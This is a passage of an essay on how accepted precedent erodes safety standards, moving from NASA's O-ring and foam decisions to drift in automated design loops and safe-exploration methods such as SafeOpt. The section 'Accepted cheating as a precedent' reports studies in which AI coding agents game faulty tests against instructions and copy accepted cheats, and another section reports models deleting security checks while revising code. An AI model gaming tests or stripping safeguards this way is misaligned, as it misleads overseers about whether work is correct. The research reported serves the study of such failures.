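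1. Engineers find a sign of possible danger, such as a burnt ring.
2. They officially acknowledge it.
3. They review the evidence.
4. Managers officially accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

If the shuttle comes back safely, the next reviewers can cite that flight as evidence. They therefore compare new damage with the last accepted result, and gradually stop comparing it with the original standard. On this account, NASA kept revising its idea of an acceptable seal without noticing how far it had moved from the 1977 standard, and nobody there ever decided to replace that standard with the 1986 one.

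In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings did not alarm people who took safety seriously. Some signals were *mixed*, because a damaged flight was often followed by a better one. Flights 13 and 14, for instance, had no ring damage. Others were *weak*, because the circumstances, such as the cold before flight 15, seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage became *routine*, and engineers took its regularity as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

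Vaughan adds two conditions that contributed to this process. Under a "culture of production", schedules and budgets left no room for a long investigation of an ambiguous problem, although NASA did stop flights for clear threats such as a cracked fuel duct. "Structural secrecy" meant that senior officials and safety staff relied on the project's own engineers for information. The layers of review above the project mostly passed its conclusions upward, so they provided less independent scrutiny than one would expect from so many layers.

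### Feynman on past success

Ten years before Vaughan's book, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, described much the same pattern in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. He writes that NASA's criteria for certifying a flight tended to become less strict over time. Reviewers often treated an earlier flight's survival as an argument for taking the same risk again. He compares this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next will be safe.

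NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The flight record could not support the managers' figure. By the 3/*n* rule, 24 flights without a loss are compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight. Even if the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights was 79%.

Feynman's main objection was that the record already showed problems. The rings were not designed to erode, so their erosion showed that the designers did not understand how the joint was working. He particularly criticized the claim of a "safety factor of three", which was based on erosion having gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail. Engineers give a bridge a safety factor so that it can carry unexpected loads without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load,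 the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

The figure also relied on a selective comparison. Thiokol had found that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, which is about three times the field-joint erosion on flight 15 but only 2.4 times the erosion on flight 2. The nozzle ring on flight 17 had lost more than 0.125 inches.

Feynman also objected to how NASA used its erosion model. The model relied on a curve fitted to experimental data, and some of the points lay at twice the curve's value, so erosion of twice the prediction would have been unsurprising. Twice the predicted maximum of 0.090 inches is 0.18 inches, well beyond what any test had shown a ring could survive.

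Feynman found that the rules for the shuttle's main engines, which a different company built, had weakened in a similar way. Originally, two sample engines each had to run for twice the certified time. Inspectors then found cracks in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds, without the factor of two. Later, officials argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

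Feynman saw no gradual lowering of standards in the flight software, although managers had recently suggested cutting back its tests. An independent group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and any error it found at that stage led to a serious investigation. The contrast with the O-rings is slightly hard to explain by the culture of NASA as a whole, because the software teams worked for the same agency on the same launches. It fits better with the narrower idea that the standard used to judge a design matters, since the software had to pass its tests whether or not the previous version had flown safely.

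### Other explanations

Many people have read the same evidence as showing that managers knowingly risked other people's lives. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the Commission's conclusion that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The Commission also found that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation at Marshall's urging and "in order to accommodate a major customer". On that view, pressure and deference explain the launch, and gradual change in what people regarded as normal had little to do with it.

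Vaughan disputes this. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarizes her book as arguing that NASA broke no rules and that nobody gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. The first claim seems too strong, because NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Commission found that it had not. The second is more plausible, because managers relied on the same arguments in reviews where they were under less pressure. But the two accounts are compatible. Years of accepted damage may explain why Mulloy found a 53°F limit unreasonable, while commercial pressure may explain why Thiokol gave way within half an hour.

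Another criticism is that, on the night before the launch, managers compared only the flights with ring damage, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The Presidential Commission plotted the undamaged flights as well. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 inspected flights at 66°F or above. (A twentieth flight in that range lost its boosters at sea, so nobody could inspect them.) If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 inspected flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250.

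However, the Commission's comparison counts only field joints. If nozzle joints are included, its own list of anomalies shows damage on ten of the nineteen warmer flights that engineers could inspect, and the contrast is much weaker. The joint that failed was a field joint, so separating the two is reasonable, but the pattern was less obvious beforehand than the plot makes it look. No plot of past flights could show what would happen at 31°F. A better chart might well have changed the decision that night, but it would not explain why NASA kept flying for four years with seals that burned.

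Perhaps the hardest objection to Vaughan's account is that "normalization" may only redescribe what happened. Any organization that accepts a series of problems and then has an accident will seem, in hindsight, to have normalized them. PSNet, a patient-safety website, notes that her concept has much in common with status quo bias, the tendency to fit new warnings into an existing belief. If "normalization" means only that people got used to the damage, it doesn't explain why they got used to burnt rings but not to cracked fuel ducts.

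Vaughan has an answer, since an observer could tell before an accident whether signals were mixed, weak or routine. Her theory implies that organizations will normalize intermittent, ambiguous problems and stop for clear ones. A proper test would need many anomalies, including those that organizations accepted without later harm. One accident isn't enough for such a test, and NASA's second accident adds less evidence than it seems to.

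### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart during reentry, killing another crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external tank and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) compares the decisions about foam with those about O-rings as examples of normalization of deviance. Foam may have come off on every mission. It had come off the tank's left bipod ramp on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. In another chapter, the Board describes a "pattern of acceptance" throughout NASA that tolerated foam problems without enough engineering justification.

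NASA made serious changes after Challenger. Vaughan notes that it began recording all anomalies so engineers could track them over time, and brought astronauts into management. But its safety offices still got their money from the programs they were supposed to oversee, and later budget cuts undid some of the improvements.

This is not independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the Board's staff. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) says that she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. The underlying facts do not depend on her, and Feynman had described the same decline in standards before she did. So there is good evidence that NASA's standards for these parts shifted with its experience, and weaker evidence for her explanation of why.

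### How far the comparison with design loops holds

Mulloy's "experience base" worked much like a reference distribution. Each accepted flight became part of it, and reviewers used it to decide what was normal at the next review. The software teams had a standard that past flights could not change. The lid manufacturer would have a similarly fixed standard if it never added new lids to its pool.

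A new lid in a pool of 100 moves the average by at most a hundredth of a radius, but NASA's managers compared new damage with the worst they had already accepted, so a single flight could move the boundary a long way. Flight 17 raised the record for nozzle erosion from 0.068 to 0.171 inches, and after that a loss of 0.075 inches looked unremarkable. A design loop would behave like this if it admitted anything no more extreme than the most extreme precedent in its pool, and one bad acceptance would then do as much harm as hundreds of additions to an average.

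In both cases, most of the individual steps look modest compared with the one before. The launch itself was an exception, because the joints were 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. Thiokol's first recommendation, to stay within the range of past flights, was in effect a conservatism rule, and it would have kept Challenger on the ground that morning. Managers were used to judging how close a flight was to earlier ones by the depth of erosion, and no launch rule covered joint temperature. Challenger therefore combined a slow drift in erosion with a sudden drop in temperature, which the usual comparison left out.

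The 53°F limit also shows a weakness of conservatism when the precedents are doubtful. It would have permitted another launch at the temperature of flight 15, which counted as a precedent because the crew had returned safely, even though hot gas had got past four primary O-rings.

A larger difference between the cases is what changed. NASA's joint stayed much the same, apart from changes such as a new putty and lighter cases, but NASA grew more tolerant of its faults. The joint was defective from the start, and the loosening standard kept it in service. By contrast, the original lids are safe, and the dangerous ones exist only because the loop later designs them.

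Nobody at NASA was trying to increase O-ring erosion. It rose and fell from flight to flight for reasons that engineers only partly understood, and the standard for acceptable erosion followed. An optimizer consistently moves toward a better score, so a design loop can drift more steadily than NASA did. The loop can also drift without the social conditions Vaughan describes. Refitting the reference distribution to whatever passed the test will cause drift even when everyone is candid and under no schedule pressure. Better communication would help only if someone had noticed a problem to report.

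NASA's engineers had physical evidence of a problem, in charred O-rings and black grease, and they argued about it for years. NASA's failure was to discount these warnings. The lid manufacturer may get no comparable warning until customers' lids begin to crack, and in that respect a design loop is in a worse position than NASA.

People can also remember an earlier standard. Ray could still tell the Commission in 1986 why he had objected to the joint in the 1970s, and Vaughan could reconstruct the changes from NASA's files. When engineers refit a model every round, its first reference distribution is lost unless someone stores a copy. Even then, the copy only helps if reviewers use it in their decisions. Ray's objections were on paper throughout the shuttle's first 24 flights, but when flight 22 came back with a burnt ring, reviewers compared it with earlier burnt rings.

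## Measured drift in systems that reuse their own accepted outputs

NASA came to accept burnt O-rings over about four years, but an automated loop can complete dozens of rounds in a few weeks. Researchers have measured several loops that reuse their own outputs and found three kinds of movement, which have very different implications for safety.

*Intended movement* is improvement in a property the loop selects for, such as the lightness of a lid. *Loss of variety* means the outputs become more alike. An *unselected decline* is a worsening in a property the loop does not select for, such as a lid's resistance to cracking. Only an unselected decline is direct evidence that protection is weakening, because a loop can raise its scores and narrow its range of designs without making any of them more dangerous.

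### Molecules

Antoniuk and colleagues' four-round search for dense molecules with a high heat of formation moved less in the intended direction than a later review suggests. In that review, *Data-driven active learning approaches for accelerating materials discovery*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) place the search's outputs multiple standard deviations beyond the range of the training data. In the original paper, the search's best combined score beat the best in the original data by at most 0.44, where a combined score adds together a molecule's standard deviations above average on the two properties. Chen, Wan and colleagues may have confused distance from the average with distance beyond the range. About a tenth of the final molecules were stable and at least three standard deviations above the original average on both properties, but some of the original molecules were already far above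 average too.

Stability changed much more. A molecule counts as stable here if a quantum-chemical simulation finds a settled shape for it without its bonds rearranging. The search did not select for stability in the first three rounds.

| Molecules | Number | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 10,206 | 99.6% |
| Round 1 | 980 | 34% |
| Round 2 | 2,433 | 15% |
| Round 3 | 48,039 | 11% |
| Round 4, selected for predicted stability | 500 | 22% |

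The biggest drop came in round 1, before any generated molecule had joined the data, so a single search was enough to cause it. The effect of the later rounds is clearer from two searches that each kept their 500 top-scoring molecules and ignored stability. The search using predictors trained only on the original molecules kept 31 stable ones, while the search using predictors retrained over three rounds kept two (0.4%). The second search used the retrained predictors' greater accuracy to reach molecules that were almost all unstable.

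Adding only stable molecules to the training data for those two predictors did not keep the next proposals stable. Screening with a widely used score for how easy a molecule is to make would not have helped either. Of the molecules that passed the score's recommended cutoff, 14% were stable, compared with 13% of molecules picked at random.

This is an unselected decline in a physical design loop, with figures for every round. Nobody is likely to make a molecule that falls apart in simulation, so the decline isn't a hazard to the public. The loop had no conservatism rule, so the result provides little evidence of how well such a rule would have worked.

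Other studies of such loops in this field report mainly the first two kinds of movement. *Active Learning for Generalizable Detonation Performance Prediction of Energetic Materials* (2026) follows a similar search through several generations and plots the predictor's error and the range of chemistry that each generation covers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) never retrain their generator in *Closed-Loop Molecular Inverse Design with Semantic LLM Surrogates*. A language model picks some of the molecules scored so far and puts them in the next prompt as references. This generally improved the scores on six drug and materials tasks, so a loop can move its outputs by changing only the examples.

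Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026), in *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, describe LASeR, a robot design loop in which evaluated designs from earlier generations guide later ones. Their own experiments did not use a loop, but they found that reasonable changes to an engineering model can substantially alter which robots count as feasible. The designs that a loop accepts and learns from could therefore depend heavily on such modelling choices.

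### A chip that descends from its own best version

Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *From Seed to BLOOM*, had AI agents redesign BOOM, an open-source processor core. Each iteration started from one of the best designs so far, added several features, tested the result and stored it. Every few iterations, another agent merged designs from different lines of descent. The best design came from iteration 34, after less than a month, and ran a standard set of benchmark programs 2.34 times as fast as the original.

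For roughly the first 300 hours, the loop selected only for the number of instructions completed per clock cycle. One merged design raised this number by 74%, but its *critical path*, the slowest chain of logic on the chip, was 2.5 times as long as the original's. Each clock cycle must be long enough for that chain to finish, so the processor would be about 30% slower overall.

The critical path ran through features added in four earlier iterations. One of them, a shortcut for fetching data from memory, caused about half the delay, and the others caused the rest. Each feature had improved the only measure the loop was optimizing. When Cui and colleagues changed the objective to actual running time, the loop fixed the problem, and by iteration 18 the critical path was shorter than the original design's.

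That repair depended on measuring timing for the right manufacturing process. The agents received timing estimates for an older 130-nanometre process whose details are public, but confidentiality rules kept them from seeing estimates for a modern 16-nanometre one. The finished design's critical path was 21% shorter than the original's in the older process but about 14% longer in the modern one.

During the loop, each design ran samples totalling fewer than 4 billion instructions. The full benchmarks run more than 30 trillion, some 7,500 times as many. They also exposed a few complex bugs that the samples had missed and that the agents could not fix without human guidance. Cui and colleagues do not say whether the loop had introduced those bugs or inherited them.

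### Models trained on their own text

Experiments with language models can run longer and cost less. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran chains of 20 generations using small models with one to two billion parameters. The first model in each chain trained on 8,000 human texts. In each later generation, a fresh pretrained model trained on 4,000 texts drawn from a growing pool. Every generation added another 4,000 texts to the pool, a fixed share of them generated and the rest human. The generated texts entered the pool unscreened, so the chains measure the effect of reuse without selection.

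On one collection of tweets, the outputs hardly changed when a sixteenth of the additions were generated. As that share rose to an eighth, a quarter and a half, the outputs became less varied in meaning, and a larger language model rated their quality lower. Raising the share above a half made little further difference. In the lid calculation, by contrast, drift rises steeply once more than half the additions are generated. The results probably differ because the search always pushes lids in the same direction, while no such selection acted on these texts.

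Some collections degraded much faster than others. To find out why, Kovač and colleagues divided four of them into 800 clusters and ran two chains on each. Clusters with a more varied vocabulary tended to lose more quality and variety, and this relationship was statistically significant in 11 of 18 regressions. Clusters with better writing tended to lose less, as did clusters with more varied meaning in most of the significant results. These are correlations, and their causes are still unclear.

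A further experiment trained each model on a mixture of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. Of 21 statistically significant effects, 18 linked a property of the human texts in one domain to changes in generated text in the same domain. If a similar pattern holds for product designs, a large stock of original pot handle designs would do little to limit drift in lid designs.

Kovač and colleagues also tracked the political lean of generated tweets, starting from five mixtures of tweets by US senators. Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing mixtures both moved toward the centre. A moderately left-wing mixture moved further left, and a moderately right-wing one crossed to the left. These shifts fit a pull toward a single point slightly left of centre. They are compatible with Hardt's result that a model trained on its own unselected output has no consistent direction of drift,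 because each generation here started from a new pretrained model that may have had its own lean. A property can therefore move steadily even without selection.

### Code that a model keeps revising

Security flaws in software are closer to the hazards that conservatism is meant to prevent. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten short programs that analysis tools and experts had found free of such flaws. They asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to improve each program ten times, each time working from its previous answer. The programs averaged 2.1 flaws in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7, and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10.

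The number of flaws depended heavily on the wording of the request. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct flaws, requests for efficiency to 124, vague requests to make the code better to 67, and requests to improve security to 38. Even among the security revisions, only 27% made a program safer on balance, mostly in the first three rounds. In one program, the model responded to the first request for speed by removing a check that kept the code within its allotted memory. The check slowed the program, and the request gave the model no reason to keep it.

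Some of the increase reflects the programs' growing complexity, since more complicated programs have more places for flaws. A 10% rise in complexity was associated with about 14% more flaws. The study also had no acceptance test, so every revision became the starting point for the next, regardless of its flaws.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran 24 programs through ten rounds of revision and compared several gates, each of which could reject a revision and keep the previous version. One gate was a security scanner, which searches code for known vulnerability patterns. Afterwards, a language model that had no part in the gating looked for weaknesses the scanner might miss. The table gives the share of revision chains that ended with more flaws than they started with. The scanner column counts only serious flaws.

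| Gate between rounds | More flaws found by scanner | More hidden flaws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Scanner | 0% | 20.8% |
| Functional tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Scanner and functional tests | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full system | 0% | 2.1% |

The scanner prevented all the decline it could detect but did not reduce the hidden decline. In one case, a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted a function that checked users' input. The scanner did not flag the deletion because the remaining code matched none of its patterns.

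Chen and colleagues go further and argue that the scanner made hidden decline worse. The evidence for that is weak. If each method ran 96 chains, as the percentages suggest, the increase from 12.5% to 20.8% amounts to eight chains, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treats a clean scan as proof of safety and attempts bigger rewrites. But they counted almost as many changed lines with the scanner (71,348) as without it (71,998).

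The full system did much better. It lists the functions and patterns that protect each program and rejects revisions that remove important ones. But it finds them partly through naming conventions and a library of known defences, so somebody had to know in advance what protection looks like. The result is good evidence for writing hazards down where possible, but the method doesn't help with hazards nobody has thought of.

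### Accepted cheating as a precedent

In the studies so far, each round starts from an earlier design or body of text. AI agents that share their work can also adopt one another's standards of conduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. An automatic check labelled submissions "accepted" if they passed the tests, and agents working in teams could read their teammates' submissions from the previous round.

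Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single example was often enough to raise the rate. In one experiment, one accepted cheat raised it from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for a newer OpenAI model. The effect depends heavily on the model, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

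Vaid also changed the official verdict while leaving everything else the same, which nobody can do with the Challenger record. Agents copied a cheat 96% of the time when it was marked as accepted, and 68% of the time when an added line marked the acceptance as reversed by an audit. Acceptance itself therefore increased copying, but agents could also learn from the example how to pass. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats copied them.

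Objections worked better before a cheat was accepted than after. When a teammate posted the same warning about a cheat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it had been accepted.

Vaid tested how cheating spreads over several rounds in twelve networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater, and every agent saw unlabelled work from six neighbours. In networks where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating can spread quickly, but this may depend heavily on the task.

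These experiments are an extreme case for a design loop because the test directly rewarded the violation. The equivalent for lids would be a strength test that every safe lid fails. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments and never retrained a model. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the effect of seeing a cheat largely disappeared. Vaid says it is still unknown whether accepted cheats would have lasting effects if they entered a training set.

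Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, passed each agent's successful submissions to the next agent as references. Over the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. But on hard tasks, where honest solutions were scarce, cheating persisted in several chains and grew in some.

### How much of this is evidence of lost protection

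Seven of these studies (Antoniuk; Cui; Kovač; Shukla; Chen and Bian; Vaid; and Hu) tracked a property that nobody was selecting for. In each study, that property got worse under at least some conditions.

Four of the seven studies only partly test the worry about design loops. Kovač's and Shukla's loops had no acceptance test, while Antoniuk's and Cui's tracked stability and clock speed, which affect whether a product works more than whether it hurts anyone. The other three, all on software, tracked a safeguard in loops where later rounds could reuse or copy tested outputs. The earlier image experiments don't fill the gap outside software, because the CIFAR-10 runs mainly measured variety and the MNIST run measured how well a model accounts for handwritten digits.

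None of the seven tracked a hazard in a physical product or compared a moving reference with a fixed one. An experiment could do both by hiding one hazard from the acceptance test and counting how often it appears in each round.

### A hidden-hazard experiment

The experiment would need a product for which engineers can already simulate two properties, such as a lid's strength on its first day and its resistance to cracking over years of use. The strength test would decide which lids enter the pool. The researchers would withhold the cracking test's results from the predictor, the search and anyone who adjusts the loop.

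1. Check the original designs with the sealed test to establish how common the hazard is at the start.
2. Run one version of the loop that refits the reference distribution every round, and another that keeps the original reference. Refit the performance predictor in both, so that only the reference differs.
3. Run a third version that refits the reference but accepts designs at random from those that pass. This separates the effect of selection from that of retraining.
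4. After every round, apply the sealed test to a random sample of the accepted designs. Record the share that fail, along with the average score, the variety of the designs and the drift from the originals.
5. Repeat each version many times from different random starting points, because designs from the same run are not independent evidence.

An experiment with too few rounds can miss dangerous drift. If researchers tested 1,000 lids each round in the earlier example, where the average thickness falls by 0.125 mm a round, they would expect to find 0.2 dangerous lids in round 5, about one in round 6, 23 in round 8 and 500 in round 12. A four-round experiment, as long as Antoniuk and colleagues' loop, would almost certainly find none and might look reassuring. If every round used the original reference, the expected share of dangerous lids would stay at its round 1 level.

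Researchers can detect drift earlier by measuring how close each lid comes to failing. A sample of 100 lids gives the average thickness to within about 0.025 mm, so a fall of 0.125 mm would be obvious after a single round. In the sealed test, they would record how many years each lid lasts before cracking, as well as whether it cracks within its expected life.

The choice of hazard could easily bias the result. For example, a search for light lids is almost certain to find the cracking hazard. Someone outside the team should choose several hazards before the loop starts, including some with no obvious connection to the objective. The results would then give a rough estimate of how often selection brings out a hazard it does not target. They would still be only a rough guide to unknown hazards, because people can only hide hazards they know about.

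The loop with the moving reference will probably produce lighter lids, and a manufacturer might reasonably accept slightly more risk in return. The researchers should therefore also compare its lids with equally light ones from a single search that uses a weaker penalty. If both groups crack equally often, the danger comes from how far the designs have moved, and taking many small steps only makes the movement harder to notice.

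Parts of this could be done with little extra work, using existing material. Fath Lipaei and colleagues' wing search could run for several rounds, with a structural simulation as the sealed test. Cui and colleagues' loop stored every chip design it produced. Anyone with those files and access to the 16-nanometre process could calculate the critical path for each ancestor of the final design and see whether the 14% loss happened gradually or in one step.

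## When a new design is a sound basis for the next one

In the hidden-hazard experiment, the loop with the fixed reference would almost certainly produce fewer dangerous lids, because it stays close to the originals. It would also never produce a lid thinner than 3.5 mm, although in the example any lid thicker than 2.5 mm is safe. A manufacturer has good reason to want the lighter lids between 2.5 and 3.5 mm thick, and under some conditions it can reach them by extending precedent.

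### The case for letting precedent move

The original lids have no special status; they happened to be on sale when the loop began. Their designers probably arrived at them by thinning earlier, heavier lids, so anyone who trusts them already trusts a series of extended precedents. If the manufacturer had fixed its reference a generation earlier, the half-millimetre rule might have excluded the 4.0 mm lids that people now cook with safely.

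A frozen reference also excludes designs for being unusual, whether or not they are dangerous. It excludes a 4.6 mm lid as strictly as a 3.4 mm one. It leaves out new evidence too. If cooks have used a 3.4 mm lid for ten years without a crack, that record is better evidence about a 3.3 mm lid than anything known about the 4.0 mm ones.

The drawback is greater in fields where existing data cover little of what is possible. *Verifier-Constrained Flow Expansion for Discovery Beyond the Data* (2026) points out that training data such as known molecules typically cover only a tiny part of the valid designs, so a generator fitted to them is unlikely to produce valid designs outside that part. A chemist looking for a new kind of drug may need designs from outside it.

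Doctors face a similar problem with new therapies. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) observe in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* that a doctor can't experiment freely, because some therapies would hurt the patient. But similar therapies often have similar effects, so the doctor can start with therapies close to those known to be safe, and each success lets the doctor try more.

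This is a good argument, and it means that movement alone doesn't make a loop unsafe. The lid loop goes wrong because it treats every accepted lid as an equally good basis for the next one.

### The safe-exploration rule

Sui and colleagues introduced an algorithm called SafeOpt, which extends precedent only as far as measured safety permits. Suppose an engineer has measured the safety of design *x*′ and wants to try a new design *x*. With perfect measurements, the rule allows this if

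*f*(*x*′) − *L* · *d*(*x*′, *x*) ≥ *h*,

where *f* is the safety value (higher is safer), *d* is the distance between the designs, *L* is the most that safety can change per unit of distance, and *h* is the lowest acceptable safety. If the inequality holds, *x* is safe even if safety falls as fast as *L* allows all the way from *x*′ to *x*. The rule requires four things.

1. At least one starting design is known to be safe.
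2. Somebody measures the safety of each new design before using it to justify another.
3. Safety changes no faster than *L*, and the engineer knows *L* in advance.
4. The threshold *h* stays where it is.

NASA failed the fourth condition because its managers measured the O-rings after almost every flight but kept raising the amount of damage they would accept.

Under this rule, unlike the half-millimetre rule, a lid can justify a large change in the next design only if the lid has a large safety margin. A lid with a small margin can be safe enough to sell but almost useless as a precedent.

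Applying the rule again from each newly measured design expands the set of permitted designs. The set stops growing when no measured design has enough margin left to justify a new one. Similarly, *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) proves that when a system improves a model of its surroundings as it explores, its safe zone never shrinks and eventually reaches an equilibrium.

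The rule will miss some good designs. A 2.2 mm lid with reinforcing ribs might outlast the originals, but the rule can't reach it if every intermediate design cracks. Sui and colleagues therefore judge SafeOpt against the best *reachable* design, since no cautious algorithm with the same information could justify going further. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) warns that a search with a badly chosen starting set and cautious settings may never get beyond that set.

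Real measurements contain errors, so SafeOpt uses a lower confidence bound in place of *f*(*x*′). In each round, it tests the design whose score is most uncertain among the permitted designs that might be the best or might enlarge the permitted set. A simpler version that selected only for high scores sometimes got stuck because it never tested the mediocre borderline designs that would have allowed it to permit new ones. A product loop that tests only its top scorers could get stuck in the same way.

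In an experiment using data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal-cord injuries, SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable settings. A standard algorithm without the safety rule soon chose settings below the threshold.

### Fatigue life as the safety value

Suppose the lid manufacturer buys a machine that repeatedly heats, pressurizes and cools a lid until it cracks, and decides that every lid must last at least 10,000 cycles. A lid 4.0 mm thick actually lasts 40,000 cycles, and each millimetre removed shortens its life by 20,000, so its life reaches 10,000 at the 2.5 mm hazard threshold. Nobody at the company knows this. The engineers are confident only that life can't fall by more than 40,000 cycles per millimetre, so they use that figure as *L*.

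The longest permitted step is the margin above 10,000 cycles, divided by *L*. If the search always takes the longest step, the first five lids are as follows.

| Thickness (mm) | Measured life (cycles) | Margin (cycles) | Longest next step (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 0.75 |
| 3.25 | 25,000 | 15,000 | 0.38 |
| 2.88 | 17,500 | 7,500 | 0.19 |
| 2.69 | 13,750 | 3,750 | 0.09 |
| 2.59 | 11,875 | 1,875 | 0.05 |

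The true rate is half of *L*, so each step covers half the remaining distance to 2.5 mm. The lids approach that thickness but never reach it, even though the search was never given the point where the hazard begins. The first step is larger than the half-millimetre rule would allow, and the fifth lid is about a quarter thinner than the thinnest lid possible with a frozen reference.

If a measurement can be wrong by up to 2,000 cycles, the engineers subtract 2,000 from each result before applying the rule. If the results happen to be accurate, the search then stops near 2.6 mm.

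If *L* is below 20,000, the first step can overshoot the hazard threshold. At 16,000, the rule would permit a lid of about 2.1 mm in the first step.

A lid that cracks on a test machine hurts nobody, so a manufacturer with such a machine could test every candidate before selling it and ignore distance. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, distinguishes constrained optimization, where only the final design has to meet the limits, from safe optimization, where every trial does. Safe optimization is necessary when the trial itself exposes someone to harm, as it does with patients, or when a product goes on sale before its long test has finished.

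### Guarantees and guesses

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on inputs that practitioners often guess. Its confidence bounds come from a statistical model, and their width is the model's uncertainty times a multiplier. A formula gives a multiplier that makes the bounds trustworthy, but this multiplier is often so large that the search can't progress. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, such as always setting the multiplier to 2.

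They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a test function with that setting, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe design. When they calculated the multiplier properly but understated the function's complexity, 1,338 runs did, and when they used the correct complexity, none did. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) notes that most algorithms of this kind still use a fixed multiplier.

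Fiedler and colleagues propose a simpler rule. The latest measurement, minus both the largest possible measurement error and *L* times the distance, must be at least *h*. The 2,000-cycle correction for lids works this way. If the starting designs are safe and both limits are correct, the search never tries an unsafe design, whatever the statistical model predicts. An engineer can also debate these limits in physical terms, which is hard to do with the complexity figure.

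That still leaves the problem of finding *L*. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes that *L* is known and describes such assumptions as very common in the field. But as Fiedler and colleagues point out, estimating *L* from trials means trying designs that must already be safe. So *L* has to come from outside the loop, for example from the physics of metal fatigue.

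### Active Flow Expansion

*Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery* adapts this reasoning to generators of molecules and proteins. Its method, ActFlow, tries to expand a model's *generable set*, the designs to which the model gives a probability density of at least τ, until the set covers every valid design. A model may give some minute probability to almost anything, so the threshold limits the set to designs the model would produce in a realistic number of attempts. Retraining a generator on its own valid output is a poor way to enlarge this set because useful designs at its edge are rare. The paper illustrates this with a bell curve that is wide in some directions and narrow in the others. Suppose there are 100 narrow directions, only designs within 60 degrees of one particular line lead to new valid territory, and 1% of samples get far enough from the centre. The paper's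 formula then gives a chance of at most about 4 in 100 million that a sample is useful.

ActFlow searches for these designs deliberately. Each round has four steps.

1. Estimate, from the verifier's past answers, how uncertain its answer would be for any new design. The verifier is whatever program decides that a design is valid.
2. Generate candidates from the distribution *q* that maximizes the expected uncertainty under *q* − β · KL(*q* ‖ *p*ₜ), where *p*ₜ is the current model.
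3. Submit the candidates to the verifier.
4. Add the answers to the record and retrain the model on the accepted designs. The method can also use rejected designs to push the model away from similar ones.

If β is very small, the search goes wherever the verifier's answer is most uncertain, including places where the model can no longer usefully predict what is valid.

The penalty in step 2 is for divergence from the *current* model, so it limits how far the model moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. Unlike the lid search, this search doesn't keep going in one direction, because uncertainty falls wherever the verifier has already checked. But the penalty doesn't pull the model back toward the original data, except in the version for peptides (short chains of amino acids), which penalizes divergence from the original model.

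#### What the theorem promises

The paper's main theorem uses almost the same inequality as SafeOpt, but replaces a design's safety with the probability that the verifier accepts it. It defines the set of designs reachable in *H* steps from some valid designs that the original model can already generate. After enough verified samples, the set of designs the model can generate contains that whole reachable set with high probability. The theorem gives no guarantee for valid designs that can't be reached from the starting designs through a chain of valid steps.

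The proof makes demanding assumptions. Validity must change smoothly at a known maximum rate, and the search must come close to finding the most uncertain design in the current generable set. Distances between designs must come from a fixed internal representation, but in practice ActFlow takes its representation from the network it is retraining. The proof also assumes that retraining keeps the model's density high on designs that the evidence has shown to be valid and low far away from them, which is much of what one would want to prove about a real generator.

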